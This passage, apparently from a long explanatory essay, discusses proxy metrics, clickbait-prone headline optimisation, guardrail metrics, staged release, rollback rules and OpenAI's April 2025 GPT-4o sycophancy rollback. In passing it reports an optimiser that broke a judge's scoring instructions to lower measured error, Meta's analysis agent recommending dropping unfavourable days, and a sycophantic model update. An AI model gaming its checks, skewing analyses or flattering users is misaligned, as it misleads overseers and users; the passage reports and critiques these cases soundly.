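The penalty made the models less persuasive. Without clean examples, the shift in the juror's belief improved by only about 27%, compared with at least 76% when persuasion was the only goal. Still, of the three, only the penalty changed what the models were rewarded for, and only its effect lasted. El and Zou's instruction to stay faithful to the source had failed in a similar way.

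### Headlines that attract without misleading

Headline writers face a milder version of this problem. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) fine-tuned a language model on real click data from Upworthy's headline tests. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a later version of the study, reports that standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

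The Marketing Science Institute, a research organisation, gives the explanation in *Optimizing Marketing Content*: A/B tests show what works but not why, so a model trained on them may learn clickbait. The proposed remedy is to find the reasons first:

1. A language model looks at small batches of headline pairs and suggests why the winners won, for example because they made readers curious or focused on one person.
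2. The researchers check whether each suggestion improves the generated headlines across the training data.
3. A search finds the best combination of suggestions.
4. The model then trains on the same headline tests, with these suggestions included as guidance.

Human evaluators preferred the guided headlines 38% of the time and the standard ones 31.5% (p < 0.001). Clickbait and hyperbole also fell, although none of the guidance targeted them.

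It isn't clear that "shocking" spread because readers clicked on it, and evaluators' preferences don't show whether they did. Headlines with the word may have won some tests when it was rare, but it would probably lose its effect if it appeared in nearly half of all headlines. In that case, the model's click predictions were wrong too, and the failure is partly the kind of prediction error found in reward models.

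A more direct approach is to penalise clickbait while the headline is being written. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that clickbait takes legitimate techniques too far. A headline can hold back a detail to interest the reader, or hold back the whole point to force a click. Their system adjusts the probability of each next word:

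log-probability + λ₁ × engagement score − λ₂ × clickbait score

The two scores come from small models trained on Reuters headlines and on clickbait versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Raising λ₂ should make the headline more restrained.

The paper's only evidence for the rewritten headlines is a few examples, and not all of them support the method. The system with the clickbait penalty rewrote the neutral headline "Apple case exposes ongoing government rift over encryption policy" as "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets". This sounds more like clickbait than the version without the penalty, which was a question about what was behind the case. Aperstein and colleagues leave tests with readers and real engagement data to future work. *From What Works to Why It Works* did compare a direct clickbait penalty with its own method, and found that the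 penalty did not improve every measure at once.

### CHASE and twenty rounds of ranking

Website owners now also rewrite pages so that AI assistants will cite them. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many of them do this repeatedly. Each round had four steps:

1. A language model ranks the 5 to 10 documents that compete to answer each query.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of citations, and picks the five that best predict success.
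3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to be more like the winners on those five features, without inventing facts.
4. A third language model scores the documents' quality at regular intervals.

After 20 rounds, resemblance to the winners was a weaker sign of quality in all six subject areas. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web documents, and by an average of 0.07 across the six areas. When the researchers replaced the winning features with random ones in three areas, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly. This suggests that optimising for the ranking, rather than rewriting itself, caused most of the fall.

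Quality stayed about the same in several areas and rose in retail. This resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation stops helping but does no harm. The correlations were low from the start, so the ranking had never predicted quality well.

### Which studies used real audiences

| Study | What the optimiser learned from | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
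| El and Zou | Simulated readers | Simulated readers and GPT-4o, plus 38 people for one comparison |
| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror | The same juror model, also used to detect forbidden tactics |
| Wang, Sudhir and Zhou | Real clicks at Upworthy | Human evaluators' preferences, among other measures |
| Aperstein and colleagues | Reuters headlines and synthetic clickbait | Selected examples |
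| Gao, Su and colleagues | A language model's rankings | A language model, with human checks on a sample |

Only the Upworthy study used real readers' behaviour as feedback. In the studies by El and Zou, Wei and colleagues, and Gao, Su and colleagues, a language model supplied the feedback instead, and a model may be easier to fool than real readers, or fooled by different things. Aperstein and colleagues' system learned from labelled headlines, without audience feedback.

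The best evidence on real audiences comes from randomised experiments on large platforms, which Sigerson and colleagues collected. Besides Facebook's feed with fewer clickbait filters, they describe three:

- Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. These users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, which can look like engagement, but gradually came back less often.
- Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones. Time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.
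- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was above that of a holdout group.

A company that chose by short-run activity could have picked the wrong version each time. But these were human-designed changes to whole products. They show that short-run engagement can conflict with lasting use, but not how often an automated headline writer would run into that conflict.

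### The cost of counting purchases

The obvious remedy is to optimise something closer to the target. For the boot shop that means purchases, which 0.1% of visitors make, compared with the 2% who click. To measure a rate *p* with a relative standard error of *r*, the shop needs

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* *r*²)

visitors. For a relative standard error of 10%, this gives 4,900 visitors for clicks and 99,900 for purchases, about 20 times as many. There are usually some proxies in between, here with invented rates for the first two after clicks:

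| Proxy | Share of visitors | Visitors needed, relative to clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the headline | 2% | 1 |
| Stays for a minute | 1% | 2 |
| Puts boots in the basket | 0.4% | 5 |
| Buys | 0.1% | 20 |

By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 5% improvement in purchases takes 6.4 million visitors per arm, or three and a half years of the shop's traffic. AdLlama's developers chose clicks over conversions for the same reason.

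### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A proxy can be bad because it is noisy or because it points the wrong way. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two problems in one number. They define proxy quality as the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = ρ / √(1 + *e*²/*s*²)

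Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, *e* is the standard error of the measured effect, and *s* is the spread of the proxy's true effects. The formula is the same as multiplying ρ by the square root of the shrinkage factor.

Suppose the shop's target is lasting sales. True effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.4 with it, and true effects on purchases 0.9. If headlines typically change both rates by about 5% of their base value, the proxy qualities are:

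| Visitors per arm | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Clicks are the better proxy up to about 148,000 visitors per arm, a month of the shop's traffic. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test, and a small business can be right to use clicks even when a large one would be wrong to.

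Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies into a weighted average, with more weight on the well-aligned ones in larger tests. They tried this on 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, using some of the tests to set the weights and the rest to judge them. "Agreement" compares significant results for the proxy and the long-term outcome, counting matches minus contradictions on a scale where higher is better:

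| Proxy | Tests with a significant result | Agreement | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, adjusted to test size | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average, fixed | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First metric alone | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second metric alone | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third metric alone | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The adjusted average did best on agreement and proxy quality, but its proxy quality of 0.30 is a low correlation. Under the paper's statistical model, a proxy of that quality correctly predicts the direction of the long-term effect about 60% of the time. These tests each had between about a million and a hundred million users.

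ρ is hard to estimate because the raw correlation across past tests can be misleading. If one arm gets keener customers by chance, both its clicks and its purchases go up, even if the headline had no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that separates this shared noise from the true effects. Many of the proxies they examined had a noise correlation of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

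The method also assumes that new changes resemble the old ones, and an automated optimiser can break that assumption. In the earlier example, if clarity and exaggeration vary independently and the shop's copywriters varied clarity five times as much as exaggeration, the correlation between true effects on clicks and on value was 0.6. If a language model varies both equally, the correlation becomes −0.7, even though the readers haven't changed. Choosing headlines by clicks could then lower value, even if it had worked for years with human-written headlines, and a shop would have to run new tests on machine-written ones to find out.

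### When clicks are a fair guide

There is still a good case for engagement metrics. People often click because something interests them, and a headline can't help sell boots if nobody clicks it. If the share of clickers who buy stays the same, sales rise in proportion to clicks, and clicks are better to count because they happen more often.

Short-run and long-run results also seldom point in opposite directions. Besides the Netflix analysis, Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the other direction. The workshop's participants thought such reversals get too much attention in the public literature because they make better stories. They also agreed that elaborate predictions of a long-run metric often do no better than the same metric measured over a short period.

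This is good evidence that a week of engagement predicts months of engagement. It is weaker evidence that engagement predicts how well the platform serves people, because the long-run outcome in these comparisons is usually also platform activity. People can keep using something that serves them badly, especially if they have few alternatives.

Some kinds of engagement seem to predict whether users will stay better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring them in depth were the best signs that users would stay, while large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading. Users with longer sessions also came back two to three hours sooner. But keen users do more of everything, so these patterns don't show that lengthening sessions would make people return. In a 21-month experiment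 at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues also describe, estimates from observational data were sometimes wrong about even the direction of the long-term effect.

The workshop's participants expected short-run metrics to do poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, such as a travel booking. Buying walking boots is much the same. The shop can reasonably rely on clicks as long as the program only rewords an accurate headline. If an edit changes what the headline promises, the share of clickers who buy may change, and the shop needs to count baskets or sales.

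## Guardrail metrics, limits on change and rollback rules

Held-out evaluation gives the boot shop a fairer measurement of a headline. The shop can also surround the loop with rules that block, slow or undo a change. A new headline meets them in roughly this order:

| Control | Example at the shop | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Every number in the headline has to match the catalogue | Invented facts, banned phrases | True statements that mislead |
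| Guardrail metric | Sales may not fall by more than 10% | Extra clicks at the expense of sales | Harm that nobody chose to measure |
| Step limit | An edit may change three words, but not the offer | A sudden jump to a very different headline | Many small steps in one direction |
| Staged release | 5% of visitors see the headline on its first day | Most of the damage from a headline that breaks the page | Small or slow harm |
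| Monitoring | A comparison with the old headline after launch | Harm that appears only after the test | Harm smaller than the noise |
| Rollback rule | The old headline returns if clicks fall too far | Further losses from the latest change | Losses from earlier changes |

### Fixed checks

A fixed check is a rule that ordinary code applies before any visitor sees the text. In El and Zou's experiment, a model changed 78 deaths to 80, and a check that compared numbers with the source would have caught the error. The same check would pass "Boots up to 70% off", because the shop has one pair at that discount. The shop could add a rule that a discount must cover a tenth of its range, but only after somebody has thought of the problem.

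*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrite the instructions of models that review contracts or rate code. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a code-rating model's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The model stopped returning ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The loop adopted the broken instructions because the average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 with the original scores to 0.92 with a constant 3.

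The later system checks each edit in a fixed order:

1. Code checks the edit. It may change at most two instructions (five in a major restructuring) and add one example. It may not tell the model to read files or run commands, and the output format has to stay the same.
2. A language model reviews the wording, looking for example for rules that fit only the test cases.
3. The system applies the edit and reruns the test cases. It keeps the edit if the pass rate is at least as high as before, and otherwise restores the last good version.

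If the code rejects an edit, the reviewer can't overrule it. This order also saves money. In one run, drafting and reviewing an edit took about 15,000 tokens (word fragments), while rerunning the tests took about 45 million.

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The effect of an edit therefore needs to be measured even after a reviewer has approved it.

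It is harder to say how much the whole arrangement helps, because Wahi ran no loops without the checks for comparison. The 13 also include the placeholder incident, which Wahi says a person caught after the automatic gate had let it through. The last step accepts any edit that does not lower the score on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so some edits will get in by luck. Wahi's best evidence that the improvements generalise is a held-out gain of 10.5 points, but that is two more correct cases out of 19. Wahi also proposes splitting the judge into four roles that argue with each other, but has not tested this.

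### Why "no significant harm" proves little

A guardrail metric is a second measurement that must not worsen by more than a set margin, even if the main score improves. For the discount headline, sales are the natural choice.

Teams often launch a change if the guardrail shows no statistically significant fall. Schultzberg reports in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that teams at Spotify usually start this way. Suppose the shop uses this rule with 10,000 visitors per arm. The old headline should bring about 10 sales and the discount headline about 8. That difference is half a standard error, so a 5% test would detect the fall about 13% of the time. It would miss even a halving of sales nearly two-thirds of the time. With fewer visitors, a harmful change would be even more likely to pass.

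A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The shop first states the largest fall it would tolerate, the margin *m*. It then assumes that the new headline is at least that harmful until the data show otherwise. With *x* for the measured change in sales and *e* for its standard error, the headline passes if

*x* − 1.645*e* > −*m*

A headline that truly lowers sales by *m* or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. With a margin of 10%, the two rules compare roughly like this:

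| Visitors per arm | Rule | Chance that a harmless headline passes | Chance that "Boots up to 70% off" passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No significant fall | 95% | 87% |
| 10,000 | Non-inferiority | 8% | 3% |
| 1,235,000 | No significant fall | 95% | Almost none |
| 1,235,000 | Non-inferiority | 80% | Almost none |

In the small test, the non-inferiority rule blocks nearly every change because 20 sales are too few to reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones.

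For an 80% chance of passing a harmless headline, each arm needs

*n* = 2.49² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

visitors. With 20,000 visitors a day, as in the holdback example, and half of them in each arm, that takes:

| Largest tolerable fall in sales | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 days |
| 25% | 20 days |
| 10% | 124 days |
| 1% | 34 years |

The shop can rule out a disastrous loss within a week, but not a moderate one. It could use baskets instead of sales as the guardrail. Baskets are four times as common, so ruling out a 10% drop would take about a month, but they are also only a proxy for sales.

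Schultzberg uses a 1% margin as an example, which is reasonable for a company of Spotify's size. He thinks a margin is useful mainly because a team has to decide how much of one metric it would give up to improve another.

### Several guardrails at once

Each extra guardrail gives a good change another chance to fail. If each of *G* independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them with probability 0.8^*G*, which for ten guardrails is less than 11%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove that a company can correct for this by planning every test with power

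1 − β / (*G* + 1)

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a good change. With three guardrails and β = 0.2, each test needs 95% power, which takes about 1.75 times the traffic. The 5% significance level for each guardrail needs no correction, because a change that fails any one of them doesn't launch.

In Spotify's simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change launched only 26% of the time under the uncorrected design, instead of the planned 80%. Under the corrected design, it launched 86% of the time. Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric falls significantly, even within its margin, or if the experiment fails a validity check, for instance because visitors were split between the two arms in the wrong proportions.

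Schultzberg reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of experiments at Spotify, but doesn't explain how these were counted. The figure is believable, given that Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that only about 12% of experiments win in the two parts of the company that run most of them. The 42% figure doesn't show how many of the blocked changes were really harmful.

A margin also applies to only one change at a time. Ten successive headline changes that each lower sales by 5% could all pass a 10% guardrail, but together they would cut the shop's sales by about 40%. A holdback group that still sees the original headline could reveal the combined loss.

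A change may also harm a metric that the team testing it doesn't watch. InfoQ (2021) describes a system at Airbnb that checks each change against other teams' metrics and escalates the change if any of those metrics falls past a threshold.

### Guardrails in an automated loop

*A/B Agent*, which tunes shopping recommendations for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, builds guardrails into the score that it uses to compare experiments:

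score = weighted gains in core metrics − λ × weighted losses in guardrail metrics

Under this formula, a large enough gain can offset a loss, which a firm margin would not allow. The agent's second strategy raised the value of sales by 2.6%, while all four guardrail metrics fell by 0.03% to 1.1%. With every weight set to 1 and no discount for noise, the strategy still scores about 1.2.

The fifth and final strategy raised the value of sales by 4.8%, and the paper also reports gains on all four guardrails. All four confidence intervals include zero, so the gains may be noise, but the intervals are good evidence that any harm was small. The worst lower limit is −0.43%, so the strategy would have passed a non-inferiority test with a 0.5% margin on every guardrail, had the researchers set one in advance. Strategy 1's 1.2% fall in livestream sales was not significant either, but its interval extended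 to a loss of 2.6%, which is outside that margin.

Rule-based checks and human reviewers screen each strategy before it goes live. The reviewers are allowed only to block risks to the system and don't judge the strategy's benefits. The paper tests the agent without parts of its memory and search, but not without the guardrail penalty or the review, so it's unknown how much either contributes.

### Limits on the size of a step

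A limit on the size of each change keeps the optimiser close to content that the shop already understands. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning and Wahi's cap on edits are two such limits, and CharacterFlywheel's ceiling on predicted win rates has a similar purpose. Small edits also make it easier to see which change caused a loss.

A series of edits within the limit can still lead to any headline. "Waterproof boots for wet hills" can become "Waterproof boots for all hills", then "Boots for all hills", then "The only boots for all hills", with no edit changing more than two words. The shop could also limit how far the text can move in total from a headline that a person has approved, or send it back to that person after every few edits.

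Small steps need more traffic to test than large ones. If the shop splits one 10% improvement into ten steps of about 1%, each step needs 100 times as much traffic as the single improvement would, so confirming all ten takes 1,000 times as much. A strict step limit can therefore make improvements so small that nearly all the changes the loop accepts pass by luck.

In Wahi's system, the optimiser's instructions allowed four edits and three new examples, but the code allowed only two edits and one new example. At least some of the optimiser's proposals failed because they broke a limit that was not in its instructions. Wahi did not compare different limits, so how much change to allow at each step is still a matter of judgement.

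### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the shop shows an accepted headline to a small share of its visitors first, then to more. The share limits how many people a bad headline can reach, but also how much the shop can learn. With 20,000 visitors a day, an alarm at two standard errors and 80% power, one day at each stage can detect roughly the following:

| Share seeing the new headline | Visitors who see it | Smallest detectable fall in clicks |
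|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 64% |
| 25% | 5,000 | 32% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 28% |

The 5% stage would reveal a broken link, but it would give almost no evidence of whether the headline is slightly worse. So the shop shouldn't treat a first day without visible problems as evidence that the headline is safe.

*A/B Agent* limits each round to 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size, which leaves the other 80% of users out of the experiment. But the agent tested each strategy for only one or two days, too short to see a novelty effect wear off.

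*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues) describes a near-real-time system that covers only the first 24 hours of an experiment, which is enough to catch major problems. Airbnb then relies on more complete results. Teams at Spotify use sequential tests to watch running experiments for losses, because daily checks with an ordinary test would raise too many false alarms (Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg, 2023, *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*).

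A language model that reads the results can add errors. Daley and colleagues built the ABTest Agent at Meta so that the model chooses which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in the report's tables and figures. The software rejects a report if a section is missing or a table doesn't trace back to a calculation. In a controlled comparison on three kinds of report, this design made repeated reports more alike.

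In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping days with unfavourable results, which would have made the analysis misleading even if the code calculated the remaining days correctly. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for attempts like this to find a favourable result, and leave launch decisions to people. They recommend fixing the metrics, success criteria and duration before the experiment starts. They don't report how many misleading analyses the audit catches, or whether launch decisions have improved.

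### Rollback is another noisy decision

A rollback rule is a condition, set in advance, for restoring an earlier version. The shop has to choose the trigger, the comparison group and the version to restore, and accept some false alarms and some delay.

The comparison group has to see the old headline at the same time, or a spell of dry weather could look like a bad headline. Suppose the shop keeps 10,000 visitors a day on each version and sounds the alarm when the new one is two standard errors behind. To detect a 5% relative fall, from 2.0% to 1.9%, with 80% power, each arm needs

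*n* = 2.84² × 2 × 0.0196 / 0.001² ≈ 316,000

visitors, or about 32 days. Other losses take more or less time:

| Relative fall in clicks | Days to detect | Clicks lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 1 | 32 |
| 20% | 2 | 79 |
| 10% | 8 | 158 |
| 5% | 32 | 316 |
| 1% | 790 | 1,581 |

When a headline loses half as many clicks per day, detection takes four times as long, so the shop loses twice as many clicks before the alarm. The headline that loses the most clicks overall may therefore be one that is only slightly worse.

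With one planned check, an equally good headline sets off a false alarm 2.3% of the time. If the shop checks every day for 32 days, the rate rises to about 14%. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces false alarms, but a 5% fall then takes 58 days to detect instead of 32.

A rollback threshold of two standard errors may be too high when restoring the old headline causes no disruption. In the earlier Bayesian example, the average challenger is 0.05 points worse than the incumbent and true effects have a spread of 0.10 points. A challenger that gained 0.25 points in its two-day test has an expected true gain of only 0.01 points. If two more days show it 0.03 points behind, the expected gain is already negative and the shop should switch back. The two-standard-error alarm would not trigger until the deficit reached 0.28 points. A high threshold makes more sense when a rollback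 is disruptive or when the initial evidence for the new version was strong.

### Which version to restore

Most systems keep the previous version ready to restore, but that version may already include earlier harmful changes. In the 20 rounds of bad headlines, eight accepted changes lowered the click-through rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. Restoring the version from just before the eighth change raises the rate to only 1.65%, which recovers an eighth of the loss.

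An alarm that compares each headline only with the one before it would probably never go off, because the program replaces each headline long before the alarm could detect a loss of 0.05 points. Even if a holdback group reveals the combined loss, the shop can undo it only if it has kept working copies of older versions. Going all the way back also discards any real improvements made since, so the shop should test a few earlier versions against each other if it has enough traffic.

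### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced most of these problems in one week when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written just after OpenAI rolled back the update, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details.

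The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. But the explanation is consistent with the finding by Meta's CharacterFlywheel team that a predictor of thumbs-up ratings favours flattery.

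Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the favourable results, and it launched the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

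A rollback rule based on engagement would probably not have helped. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. More traffic or a stricter acceptance rule would only have strengthened the case for launching it. Complaints began immediately after the release, and OpenAI acted within days, far sooner than the shop could detect a 5% fall in clicks.

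OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and, in some cases, an opt-in trial before release. These measures address the failure it described, but OpenAI published its accounts within days of the rollback, too early to know whether the measures work. Blocking launches on testers' impressions will also stop some good updates, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how many.

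The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.
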